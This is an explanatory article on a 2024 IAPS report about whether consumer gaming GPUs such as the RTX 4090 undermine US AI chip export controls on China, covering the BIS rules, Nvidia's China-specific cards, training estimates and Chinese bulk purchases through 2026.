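# The 2024 IAPS report on gaming GPUs and US AI chip export controls

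## How gaming cards came under the chip controls, 2022 to early 2024

*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* is a 2024 report by Erich Grunewald, a former software engineer and a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It is about a possible gap in the US rules meant to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Those rules mainly cover data center chips, but gaming graphics cards sold in ordinary shops can do some of the same work. Grunewald asked how much a determined Chinese buyer could gain from such cards.

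A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Chip makers developed GPUs for video games, which repeat the same calculations for millions of pixels in every frame. AI developers also came to rely on GPUs to train models, or build them from data, because training requires a vast number of multiplications that can run in parallel. Nvidia, the leading maker, sells data center GPUs such as the H100 for servers and consumer GPUs such as the RTX 4090 for gaming PCs.

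One chip is far too slow to train a large model. Researchers measure a model's compute, the amount of calculation it needs, in floating-point operations (FLOP). A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a round number used for illustration, would take one RTX 4090 about 960 years, running without pause at its top 16-bit speed of about 330 trillion operations per second. Ten thousand of them would need five weeks if they lost no time passing results to one another. In practice they lose a good deal, so the speed of the links between chips also matters. According to IAPS, a cutting-edge model usually requires tens of thousands of data center GPUs.

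### The two tests of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, restricted these chips in October 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design and test weapons, including nuclear ones, to speed up military decisions, and to monitor its own citizens. It also pointed to China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which removes barriers between civilian research and the defense industry, making it hard to tell a harmless buyer from a military one. The controls also had a broader aim. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies like AI, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the think tank CSIS.

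Exporters now needed a license to send a listed chip to China, and BIS would review most applications with a presumption of denial. A chip made the list only if it met two conditions together:

- It could exchange data with other chips, memory aside, at 600 gigabytes per second or more, adding up both directions.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, times the length of each operation in bits, came to 4,800 or more. A chip could reach that with 300 trillion operations at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

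Gaming cards fell outside the controls because they did not meet the first condition. Nvidia's RTX 4090, launched that same month, was fast enough at arithmetic to pass the 4,800 threshold. But it exchanges data with the rest of the computer through a PCI Express 4.0 slot, which carries roughly 64 gigabytes per second, about a tenth of the bandwidth threshold. Nvidia's specifications also list 1,008 gigabytes per second between the chip and the card's own memory, but BIS did not count memory traffic.

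A test of link speed makes sense if the concern is large clusters, but Nvidia could easily get around it by slowing the links without reducing computing speed. Fortune (2023) reported that the company designed the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market to do this. The A800 matched the computing speed of the A100, then a standard chip for AI training, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600.

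### Total processing performance

BIS responded on 17 October 2023 with a second rule under the same main title, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS wrote that it had learned that chips outside the first rule could train AI models nearly as well as chips inside it. The new criteria contain no link-speed test. In the same document, BIS told a commenter that it was retaining the transfer rate, but the legal text does not include it, and the National Law Review also reported its removal.

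What remained was a measure of arithmetic under a new name, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The industry counts that as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the maker's datasheet. If a chip runs at different speeds for different bit lengths, the exporter must use the combination that gives the highest TPP. The exporter must also use the "dense" speed. Nvidia often advertises a figure twice as high that assumes sparsity, a shortcut for data in which many of the values are zero.

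The RTX 4090 and the H100 both exceeded the new threshold, which was again a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia lists the RTX 4090 at 330.3 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 330.3 by 16 gives a TPP of about 5,285, about 10% over the threshold. The 8-bit figure, 660.6 trillion, gives the same TPP. Nvidia advertises the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity, or about 989 trillion without it. That gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

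The RTX 4090 even had a higher TPP than the A100, whose 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits give it a TPP of 4,992. But TPP is based on a chip's highest listed figure, which for gaming cards may not be the one that matters in training. Chips used for training usually multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running totals at 32 bits. Nvidia's figure for the RTX 4090 drops to 165.2 trillion operations per second in that mode, while the A100's stays at 312 trillion.

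A threshold on TPP alone would also have let a buyer collect many small data center chips, each below 4,800, that together matched a restricted one. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A data center chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 now fell into the strictest class if its density reached 5.92. BIS also created a milder class for data center chips with moderate performance and density.

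### Where the label decides

The density test applies only to data center chips. In a note to the new criteria, BIS exempted chips that were "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and had a TPP below 4,800. It explained that it did not want the wider criteria to cover more and more non-data-center chips over time. However, the 4,800 ceiling is fixed, and gaming cards get faster with each generation.

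The table applies the rule to five Nvidia products, using the company's published speeds and chip sizes.

| Product | Market | TPP | Performance density | Export to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Data center | about 15,800 | about 19 | Needs a license |
| L40 | Data center | about 2,900 | 4.8 | Needs a license or a License Exception |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | about 5,285 | 8.7 | Needs a license or a License Exception |
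| RTX 4090 D | Gaming | about 4,700 | 7.7 | Outside the control |
| RTX 4080 | Gaming | about 3,120 | 8.2 | Outside the control |

The L40 and the RTX 4090 use the same chip design, Nvidia's AD102. The L40 has a lower TPP and a much lower density than the RTX 4080, yet an exporter must clear the L40 with BIS and can ship the RTX 4080 freely. If Nvidia sold the RTX 4080 for servers, its density would put it in the same class as the H100. The law firm Baker McKenzie told clients that the rule left out "certain high end gaming chips", but the RTX 4090 was not one of them.

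A chip's treatment under the rule therefore depends heavily on what the company designs it for and how it advertises it. *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*, a note from another law firm, Akin, pointed out that BIS did not make the phrase more precise when it corrected the rule in spring 2024. BIS could use purely technical limits instead, but chip makers had already shown that they could quickly design around them, and IAPS would advise BIS to keep the distinction for the time being.

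### A license requirement with an exception attached

The RTX 4090 had a TPP above 4,800, so it could not use the exemption for non-data-center chips and needed a license for export to China. Nvidia (2023) listed it alongside the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40 and L40S in a securities filing on the day of the announcement. Any license application would have faced the usual presumption of denial.

But BIS had also created a License Exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which let exporters ship certain controlled chips without an individual license under set conditions. In the preamble, BIS described it as for "Consumer-Grade ICs With AI Capabilities" (ICs are integrated circuits, or chips). Data center chips in the strictest class were not eligible. The RTX 4090's TPP put it in that class, but it could qualify because Nvidia did not design or market it for data centers.

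To use the NAC exception, an exporter needed a written purchase order and had to notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping. BIS would review the notice with the other export control agencies for national security risks, then tell the exporter whether it could use the exception. One notice covered repeat shipments under the same order. Exporters could not use NAC for military end uses or military end users, or to avoid the separate license requirements for companies on the Entity List, the US government's list of restricted foreign parties.

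Exporters had no right to the exception, despite its name, because BIS could refuse it. IAPS describes it as being at BIS's discretion and judges that Chinese buyers had "partial, but not unfettered" legal access to consumer GPUs. BIS asked for notice only when a card crossed the border. One Chinese firm could then sell the card to another without telling BIS, as long as the rules did not bar the new buyer. This is a sizeable gap for tracking stockpiles, since BIS would know the first buyer of a batch of cards and perhaps nobody after that.

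The government was also in less of a hurry to control gaming cards. The rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023, but on 23 October officials told Nvidia that the controls applied immediately to its data center products with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) lists these as the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S, without the RTX 4090.

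In April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) split the NAC license exception in two. NAC still required notice to BIS and continued to cover China and other countries under US arms embargoes, as well as companies headquartered there. A new exception, which required no notice, covered another group of countries.

### The RTX 4090 D

In late December 2023, Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 D for the Chinese market, a top gaming card it could sell there without asking BIS for anything. The card has the same AD102 chip, boost clock and 24 gigabytes of memory as the RTX 4090, but Nvidia enabled only 14,592 of the chip's basic processing cores, compared with 16,384 on the original. Peak speed at 16 bits falls in proportion, from 330.3 to about 294 trillion operations per second, and multiplying 294 by 16 gives roughly 4,700.

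The card's performance score is 2% below the export limit. Nvidia enables the card's cores in blocks of 256. One more block would have raised the score to about 4,790, still within the limit, but two would have exceeded it. Nvidia almost certainly cut the card down to fit the rule. Chinese buyers lost about 11% of peak arithmetic performance but no memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip can read and write its memory), because BIS had not limited bandwidth.

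PC Gamer described the card as an apparent attempt to get under both the TPP and performance density limits, but only TPP can have mattered, because the density limit didn't apply to gaming cards. The RTX 4090 D has a performance density of 7.7, well over the limit of 5.92, so an exporter would need a license for it if Nvidia sold it for servers.

Weeks before the RTX 4090 D launched, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip makers that if they redesigned a chip around a control threshold in a way that let China use it for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." BIS did not do this with the RTX 4090 D, and Nvidia went on to make more gaming cards for China. The restraint was defensible because cards with slow connections to each other are poorly suited to building a cluster, and BIS had said it wanted to leave civilian trade alone where it could. The strength of that defense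 depends on how many cards a buyer could collect and how well they would work together.

Before working on gaming cards, Grunewald studied chip smuggling with Michael Aird, then acting co-director of IAPS. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) examined possible smuggling routes, quantities and countermeasures. They published it on 4 October 2023, thirteen days before BIS announced its second rule, and the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, cited their work in its comments to BIS on that rule (CNAS, 2024, footnotes). Gaming cards raised a different problem, since a buyer could get many of them lawfully. People who followed the controls knew about the possibility, but to the knowledge of IAPS nobody had comprehensively analyzed how much it mattered. The 2024 report estimated what AI Chinese actors could build if they tried to acquire as many high-end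 cards as they could.

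## What the 2024 report estimated about training and stockpiling

IAPS published the report in May 2024. Grunewald reviewed the technical literature and interviewed experts in distributed computing (splitting one job across many machines) to judge how well gaming cards could train large models. Grunewald also simulated how many cards Chinese buyers could collect up to 2035. This account is based on the report's executive summary; Appendix B describes the simulations in detail. The performance figures are less certain than results from a test on a large cluster of gaming cards would be, because they come from the literature and interviews.

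### Why gaming cards train large models more slowly

IAPS estimated that data center GPUs would train large models about three times faster than consumer GPUs in 2025, and about five times faster in 2035. It attributed the gap mainly to gaming cards' lower peak speed and memory bandwidth. The table compares the RTX 4090 with the server version of the H100.

| | RTX 4090 | H100 | H100 ÷ RTX 4090 |
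|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second, with 32-bit running totals | 165 trillion | 989 trillion | 6.0 |
| Memory | 24 GB | 80 GB | 3.3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,008 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | 3.3 |
| Link to other chips | 64 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 14 |
| Maximum power | 450 W | 700 W | 1.6 |
| Price | $1,599 (at launch) | about $30,000 | 19 |

The RTX 4090's speed, bandwidth and power are from D-Central's *AI GPU Database*, and the H100's price is from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). The other figures are from Nvidia.

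In training, a GPU repeatedly reads a batch of data and the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), multiplies them together, calculates the error in the result, and changes the parameters slightly. The H100 can be up to six times faster than the gaming card at the large multiplications, which keep the arithmetic units busy. Its lead falls to about three times in steps such as adding two long lists of numbers, which involve so little arithmetic that the chip mostly waits for its memory. For this pair of cards, the IAPS figure of three seems to understate the H100's advantage, but IAPS was comparing the two classes of GPU in general, and chips rarely reach their peak speeds in practice.

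A GPU also needs enough memory for its share of the model. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), a critique of US chip controls from the University of California, Berkeley, describes memory size as the main constraint on training large models. A common training method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 1,120 gigabytes, not counting the data. That would take the memory of 14 H100s or 47 RTX 4090s. The more pieces engineers split a model into, the more time the chips spend exchanging results.

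Gaming cards are weakest at those exchanges because their links to other chips are about 14 times slower. Engineers can reduce the traffic, for example by having each card work through several batches before it shares its results. IAPS expected that, with a substantial engineering effort, gaming cards would lose only some throughput, and that slow links would not be the main reason for the loss. That expectation is probably the least secure part of the technical case, because communication tends to take up more of the time as a cluster grows, and the IAPS scenarios involve hundreds of thousands of cards.

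IAPS expected the gap between gaming and data center GPUs to widen because data center GPUs were improving faster. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, 2026) also found rapid growth in their computing and memory performance. The next generation of cards fits the forecast so far. The RTX 5090, launched in January 2025, has a memory bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second according to D-Central, 78% more than the RTX 4090. But Nvidia's B200, the data center GPU of the same generation, reaches about 8,000. The gap in memory bandwidth therefore grew from 3.3 times to about 4.5 times in one generation.

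GPU makers also have a commercial reason to keep the gap, since they earn more if companies buy expensive server products. IAPS noted that Nvidia had artificially limited the AI performance of some gaming cards, and the RTX 4090 appears to be one of them. Its speed halves when it adds up results in 32-bit precision, while the L40S, a data center card with the same chip design, reaches about 362 trillion operations per second in that mode. Nvidia could therefore make a much better gaming card for AI training without designing a new chip. IAPS warned that the trend might reverse if gaming cards became the only way for GPU makers to earn money from China's AI market.

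### Drivers, card shape and a license

IAPS thought that engineers could probably manage the practical obstacles too. One is the driver, the software a computer uses to control its graphics card. Nvidia's drivers let data center GPUs pass data directly to one another, but gaming cards have to send it through the computer's main processor and memory, which is slower. Gupta and colleagues point out that this restriction comes from the driver, not the chip. In 2024 the startup Tiny Corp released a modified RTX 4090 driver that removed it, which supports the IAPS view, but the new driver does not make the card's slot any faster, so most of the gap in link speed remains.

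The shape of gaming cards also makes them awkward to fit in servers. Makers design them for roomy desktop cases, and an RTX 4090 usually takes up three or more slots, while a server typically packs eight GPUs into a box 3.5 to 7 inches high. Someone therefore has to rebuild either the card or the server, and Chinese workshops were already refitting cards in 2024. Some refits also double the RTX 4090's memory to 48 gigabytes, but main-horse found in *Testing the 4090 48GB* that this left its computing speed and memory bandwidth about the same.

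The remaining obstacle is legal. Morris reported in *Nvidia Bars Use of its Consumer Video Cards in Data Centers* (2018) that Nvidia had changed its license terms to prohibit using GeForce and Titan cards in data centers. GeForce is the gaming line that includes the RTX 4090. Nvidia made an exception for blockchain work, which is mainly cryptocurrency mining. The company said consumer cards could not cope with the heat and heavy use of a data center, although mining is also heavy use. Nvidia also had a financial interest in the restriction, since a top gaming card then cost about $700 and a data center GPU nearly $10,000. The price gap that IAPS described in 2024 therefore already existed.

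The license comes with the driver and is a contract with Nvidia, so breaking it is not in itself an export violation. IAPS saw the practical consequence as limited access to warranties and support. That may not worry a buyer already trying to get around US policy, but it seems to matter to other companies. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a proposal for verifying how countries use AI chips, note that major companies do not exploit the price advantage of gaming cards, for legal and practical reasons. They cite the IAPS report for this, so it is not independent evidence. Still, it suggests that the obstacles are enough to deter companies that can freely buy an H100.

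### What the lower price is worth

IAPS estimated that high-end consumer GPUs cost less than a tenth as much as data center GPUs, with theoretical performance per dollar about three to six times higher. These ratios are consistent with the training estimates. If a gaming GPU costs a tenth as much as a data center GPU and trains a third as fast, it provides about 3.3 times as much training per dollar. If data center GPUs are five times as fast by 2035 and relative prices stay the same, gaming GPUs would provide only twice as much.

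The RTX 4090 and H100 prices in the table give a similar range. The H100 costs about 19 times as much as the RTX 4090 and is six times as fast with 32-bit totals, so the RTX 4090 offers about 3.2 times (19 ÷ 6) as much peak performance per dollar. With 16-bit totals, the H100 is only three times as fast, and the RTX 4090's advantage rises to about 6.3 times. The lower figure applies better to training, which usually needs 32-bit totals.

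A buyer saves about $25,000 on cards for each H100 replaced with three RTX 4090s, but needs more servers, network equipment and space, as well as engineers to make it all work. The extra electricity costs little by comparison. Three RTX 4090s draw up to 1,350 watts, compared with 700 for the H100, a difference of about 5,700 kilowatt-hours over a year of constant use, or $570 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Networking and engineering could take a much larger share of the savings, and the IAPS ratio of three to six does not include them.

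A test by io.net, which sells computing on clusters of this kind, suggests how much the advantage can shrink. Peck reports in *Study finds consumer GPUs can cut AI inference costs* that clusters of RTX 4090s delivered 62–78% of the output of H100 hardware at about half the cost, or roughly 1.2 to 1.6 times as much output per dollar. Costs fell by up to 75% for jobs that could wait. The test covered inference, or running a finished model for users. Training a large model usually requires more communication between chips, so gaming cards would probably compare less well with H100s in training.

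### Three scenarios to 2035

The report calls the Chinese actors who collect the cards "the stockpiler". Its three scenarios place them under different constraints.

| Scenario | How the stockpiler gets cards | How likely IAPS considered it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Imports them legally, while trying not to provoke stricter controls | Likely, if controls on Chinese chip making largely succeed and policy on consumer GPUs does not change much |
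| Massive investment | Spends heavily on legal imports and keeps broad access to the market | Implausible, because BIS would probably respond; an upper bound |
| Improved enforcement | Has less access to legal imports and also has to buy through illicit trade | No likelihood stated in the summary |

IAPS concluded that a well-funded effort could build a supercomputer from hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could reduce that number by half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.2.

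Even after that large cut, the remaining cards would be a serious resource. Using the IAPS speed ratios, 316,000 gaming cards would do the work of about 105,000 data center GPUs in 2025, or about 63,000 in 2035. In 2024, developers typically trained cutting-edge models on tens of thousands of data center GPUs. But the computing power needed for such models keeps growing, and cards bought early in the decade would be old by the end of it. IAPS did not expect a stockpile to let China keep pace with the leading developers.

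It also compared the stockpile with China's own chip production. The gaming cards would likely provide at most a fifth as much compute as IAPS forecast from Chinese-made AI chips in its baseline scenario. IAPS considered that scenario likely if US controls on Chinese chip making largely succeeded. If the controls work better than IAPS assumed, China will make fewer AI chips, and the gaming cards will matter more because the same stockpile will be a larger share of the total.

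Secrecy would also be difficult at this scale. Aarne and Petrie argue that stockpiling becomes more obvious as one buyer takes a larger share of the gaming cards on sale, and that intelligence agencies would probably notice large-scale use by states or major companies. This supports the IAPS view that the massive investment scenario is implausible. It is less reassuring about the baseline scenario, in which the stockpiler buys legally and tries not to cause alarm, because noticing the purchases would not stop them unless BIS then refused the exports.

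### A training run the size of GPT-4

IAPS forecast that a stockpile would be enough to quickly replicate GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Within five years, it would also be enough to train a model with as much compute as IAPS expected OpenAI to use for its next major model, which IAPS called "GPT-5".

A simple calculation, which is not part of the IAPS simulations, shows why the GPT-4 forecast is plausible. Suppose a buyer has 100,000 RTX 4090s, each with a peak speed of 165 trillion operations per second, the figure D-Central lists. Suppose also that the cluster averages 30% of its peak speed because the chips spend time waiting for memory and one another. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train.

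100,000 × 165 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.30 = 4.95 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second

(2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>) ÷ (4.95 × 10<sup>18</sup>) ≈ 4.24 million seconds, or about 49 days

The cards would cost about $160 million at the launch price and draw up to 45 megawatts, without counting the rest of the equipment.

The 30% utilization figure is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. If slow links cut utilization to 15%, the run would take 98 days. Better enforcement would have a larger effect. If it cut the number of cards by a factor of 3.2, with utilization at 30%, the run would take about 155 days, a delay of three and a half months, though a buyer with that much money and patience could still complete the run.

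Larger models would be harder to train. A run with ten times GPT-4's compute would occupy the same 100,000 cards for 16 months. A million cards could do it in 49 days, but only if engineers could keep a cluster that large working at 30% of its peak. This helps explain why the "GPT-5" forecast had a longer horizon. That forecast was about the amount of compute that IAPS, writing in 2024, expected GPT-5 to use. The model OpenAI released under that name in August 2025 may have used more or less.

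Compute is also an imperfect guide to a model's abilities because developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same hardware. Gupta and colleagues argue that this progress undermines controls based on chip performance. If they are right, a stockpile of a given size becomes more useful over time, and matching GPT-4's abilities takes less compute than OpenAI originally used. Aarne and Petrie respond to this kind of argument by saying that the same advances usually also help developers with more compute, so those developers stay ahead. Both points can be true, since efficiency gains could let a stockpiler reach a fixed level such as GPT-4 sooner without bringing it any closer to the frontier.

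### When IAPS expected little stockpiling

Whether anyone in China would make such an effort depended mostly on the alternatives. IAPS expected Chinese AI chips to perform about as well as high-end gaming cards. If China could make many more of them and build a thriving software ecosystem around them, Chinese developers would have little reason to use gaming cards except in the short term. The software ecosystem matters because developers have written much of their AI software for Nvidia's chips, and moving it to another maker's takes time. A gaming card runs Nvidia's software from the start, an advantage that the price and speed comparisons do not include.

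IAPS named two other factors, smuggling and cloud access. Smuggled H100s avoid most of the engineering problems of gaming cards but cost much more. Buyers can also rent data center GPUs from a cloud company, in the West or in a third country, without importing anything.

Developers in China could also legally buy data center chips such as the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the October 2023 rule. The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, fewer than the RTX 4090, but it has 96 gigabytes of memory and much faster links between chips. Gupta and colleagues report that the Chinese company Tencent used H20s to train Hunyuan-Large, a leading open model released in November 2024. For a large developer in China, a chip like this was a more natural choice than a gaming card as long as the US and Chinese governments both allowed its sale.

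## What Chinese buyers did from 2024 to 2026

Small workshops in China were already converting gaming cards for AI before IAPS published its report. In November 2023, weeks after BIS announced controls on the RTX 4090, hardware news sites published photographs from China of workers stripping RTX 4090s and moving the chips to new boards. For an August 2025 documentary on the trade in restricted Nvidia GPUs, the PC hardware YouTube channel GamersNexus filmed a Chinese repair shop that does this work. By 2026 the country's largest technology companies were ordering Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards in bulk.

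### What a refit changes

To refit a card, a technician heats it until the GPU comes loose, then solders the unchanged GPU to a new board with room for memory chips on both sides. Two memory chips share each channel to the GPU, so a refitted RTX 4090 has 48 gigabytes of memory but no extra bandwidth. The workshop usually replaces the cooler as well. A gaming card's open fans spread hot air around a roomy case, while the new "blower" fan pushes it out at one end of the card. The refitted card is only about two slots thick, so a server can hold eight.

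The extra memory matters because a model has to fit in the memory of the cards that run it. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, needs 140 gigabytes for the parameters alone. That takes six ordinary RTX 4090s or three refitted ones, and using fewer cards reduces the traffic over the slow links between them. Training the same model by the common method needs 1,120 gigabytes, which would take 24 refitted cards instead of 47 ordinary ones.

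The refitting work has since moved to the next generation of cards. Kaneko (2026), in *NVIDIAの最上位グラボ「GeForce RTX 5090」高騰の裏で、“AIサーバー用に大量魔改造”が横行か*, describes reports of large Chinese factories that refit RTX 5090s for AI, although the US restricts exports of that card to China. *2300多亿抢工作站显卡，大厂等它来救急* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that some traders were hoarding RTX 5090s and that the price had passed 50,000 yuan (about $7,500). Nvidia's US launch price was $1,999.

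At $7,500, an RTX 5090 no longer has the price advantage that IAPS described. It costs a quarter as much as an H100 at $30,000, but its peak speed with 32-bit accumulation, about 210 trillion operations per second, is only about a fifth of the H100's. However, buyers in China could not get data center GPUs at US prices either. *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (Mujtaba, 2026) cites Financial Times interviews with chip traders, who said the black-market price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 data center GPUs had doubled in six months to more than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). An RTX 5090 at $7,500 offers about 1.7 times as much peak performance per dollar as that server, less than the three to six times that IAPS had estimated.

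### The cards Nvidia made for China

Nvidia continued to design cards around the US limits, as it had with the RTX 4090 D. In January 2025 it launched the RTX 5090 D, which had the same memory and number of processing cores as the RTX 5090 but slower AI arithmetic. Nvidia advertised 2,375 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity, compared with 3,352 trillion for the RTX 5090. Without sparsity, the RTX 5090 D's TPP works out to 4,750, just below the limit of 4,800.

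In April 2025 the US government also began to restrict chips by memory bandwidth, with a limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second according to press reports. The RTX 5090 D was well above that. In August Nvidia replaced it with the RTX 5090 D V2, which has less memory and lower bandwidth. Nvidia also offered two cards for professional workstations.

| Card | Type | Memory | Memory bandwidth | What happened in China |
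|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 D | Gaming | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | Nvidia replaced it with the D V2 |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | Gaming | 24 GB | 1,344 GB/s | Reports of refused import permits |
| RTX Pro 6000D | Workstation | 84 GB | 1,398 GB/s | A regulator told large companies to cancel orders; Nvidia later discontinued it |
| RTX Pro 5500 | Workstation | 84 GB | 1,398 GB/s | Orders far above planned production |

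The RTX Pro 5500 appeared on Nvidia's website in September 2026. According to 凤凰网, it uses the same GB202 chip as the RTX 5090, with the same 21,760 cores. It has about a fifth less bandwidth than the gaming card but more than two and a half times the memory, which is a good trade for a company that wants to run large models.

The RTX Pro 5500 is also hard to place under BIS's distinction between data center chips and all others. In *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, Stan (2026) describes it as a card for powerful professional computers, not for large data center clusters. But 凤凰网 points to its 600-watt power limit, its design for server racks and its choice of air or liquid cooling, and concludes that it is really meant for company server rooms. If Nvidia marketed a chip this fast for data centers, exporters would at least have to notify BIS. Because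 Nvidia sells it as a workstation card, they can ship it to China freely. BIS wrote the exemption to avoid restricting civilian trade, and the card seems far from that purpose.

### Beijing's changing policy

For cards that complied with the US rules, the main remaining obstacle was the Chinese government. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). The government wanted companies to use Chinese chips instead.

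It is hard to say how many sales the order prevented. Several companies had indicated that they would buy tens of thousands of the cards. But the Korean journalist 권 (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, reports that Chinese companies thought the card too expensive for its performance, and Stan writes that they were hoping Washington would allow something better. The companies may have planned to buy the cards despite these reservations, since tens of thousands is a small number for companies of their size. The card's price in China doubled after Nvidia discontinued it, so by 2026 buyers evidently no longer thought it too expensive.

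Reports about the RTX 5090 D V2 conflict. Mujtaba wrote in June 2026 that even the Chinese did not want it, which suggests weak demand. But according to the headline of an article Mujtaba linked to, China was refusing to issue import permits. A complete and lasting ban would be hard to reconcile with the number of gaming cards Chinese companies were buying, though they may have bought them before any ban or bought other models.

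Beijing had clearly relaxed its position by late summer. It let ByteDance and Tencent import 10,000 H200 data center GPUs each, according to Engadget's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*. In September the government signaled that some companies could buy the RTX Pro 5500 because they lacked the computing power to run their chatbots and agents, Liu reported in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*. At the end of that month the industry ministry asked companies to declare how many of the cards they planned to buy and for what purpose, and told some of them that it intended to approve the purchases. Exporters do not have to notify BIS of sales, so the ministry could end up knowing more than BIS about where the cards go.

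### More than a million cards

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs to make up for a shortage of AI computing power. They bought them in a single year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*. The story relies on industry insiders, so the number is a better guide to the scale of the purchases than to the exact total. Few of the cards could have been RTX Pro 5500s, because Nvidia had not yet begun commercial deliveries of that model.

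IAPS had forecast that a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years. Chinese companies together reached that range in about one year, though the figures are not quite comparable because IAPS did not count workstation cards. Even so, buying on this scale looks more like the "massive investment" scenario, which IAPS considered implausible, than like quiet stockpiling meant to avoid provoking stricter controls.

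At the IAPS ratio for 2025, a million gaming cards could train models as fast as about 333,000 data center GPUs, though this is best treated as a rough upper bound. If all the cards were full RTX 5090s, their combined peak speed with 32-bit accumulation would equal that of about 212,000 H100s or 93,000 of the newer B200s. Cut-down and older cards are slower. None of these figures accounts for time lost to slow links between cards.

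A million cards spread across many companies also could not train a model together unless they shared a fast network and worked on the same job. Suppose 50 companies each owned 20,000 RTX 5090s and ran them at 30% of peak speed. If they pooled all their cards without further losses, they would match GPT-4's estimated training compute in about four days, while a single company would need more than six months. But companies that compete with one another and need their cards to serve customers have little reason to pool them.

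The IAPS forecast about GPT-4 looks sound in hardware terms, because China acquired more than enough cards in total. But Chinese developers did not need a stockpile of gaming cards to build GPT-4-class models, as Tencent had shown with Hunyuan-Large.

The "GPT-5" forecast is harder to judge because OpenAI changed how it used its compute. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier, and had put more effort into the later stages of training. If IAPS extrapolated from the steep increases between earlier numbered models, it overestimated the compute GPT-5 would need. A stockpiler could then match the real model sooner than IAPS forecast, but would still not have caught up with the frontier.

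### Orders and deliveries of the RTX Pro 5500

The orders for the RTX Pro 5500 are larger than the purchases reported in October, but most are only orders so far. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million cards at about $11,400 each, according to a Reuters report that Stan summarizes, and orders from all of China passed 6 million. 정 (2026) reports in *중, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* that Chinese orders had passed 10 million by December.

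Nvidia cannot make nearly that many. One of the Reuters sources said the company could produce at most 3 million worldwide in 2027, and another said it had told partners to expect only 5–10% of what they asked for. For the three large companies, that would mean roughly 150,000 to 300,000 cards, which at the IAPS ratio would match the training speed of 50,000 to 100,000 data center GPUs. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) puts the first deliveries at tens of thousands of cards by early 2027, about 1% of the 6 million ordered.

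Some of the demand is probably inflated, because a company that expects to receive a tenth of its order has a good reason to ask for more than it needs. On 13 October, Tansun Technology, a company listed in Shenzhen, publicly disclosed a smaller planned purchase of 20,000 of the cards, worth about $228 million at the reported price. It warned investors that shortages or foreign technology restrictions could delay or reduce the delivery.

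Chinese companies are ordering the RTX Pro 5500 mainly because it is one of the most powerful Nvidia products that they can legally buy. Low prices do not explain these orders, since the card costs more than a third as much as an H100 at US prices. IAPS had estimated that gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as an H100.

### Inference first, then training

The large companies planned to use the RTX Pro 5500 mainly for inference, according to three people who spoke to Reuters. Inference suits such cards much better than training does. A server can send each user's request to one card or a small group of cards, which don't need to exchange data with the cards serving other users. Slow links between cards therefore matter much less, and a company can add cards in several places without building one large cluster. IAPS concentrated on training, so its forecasts barely cover what seems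 to be the main use of these cards.

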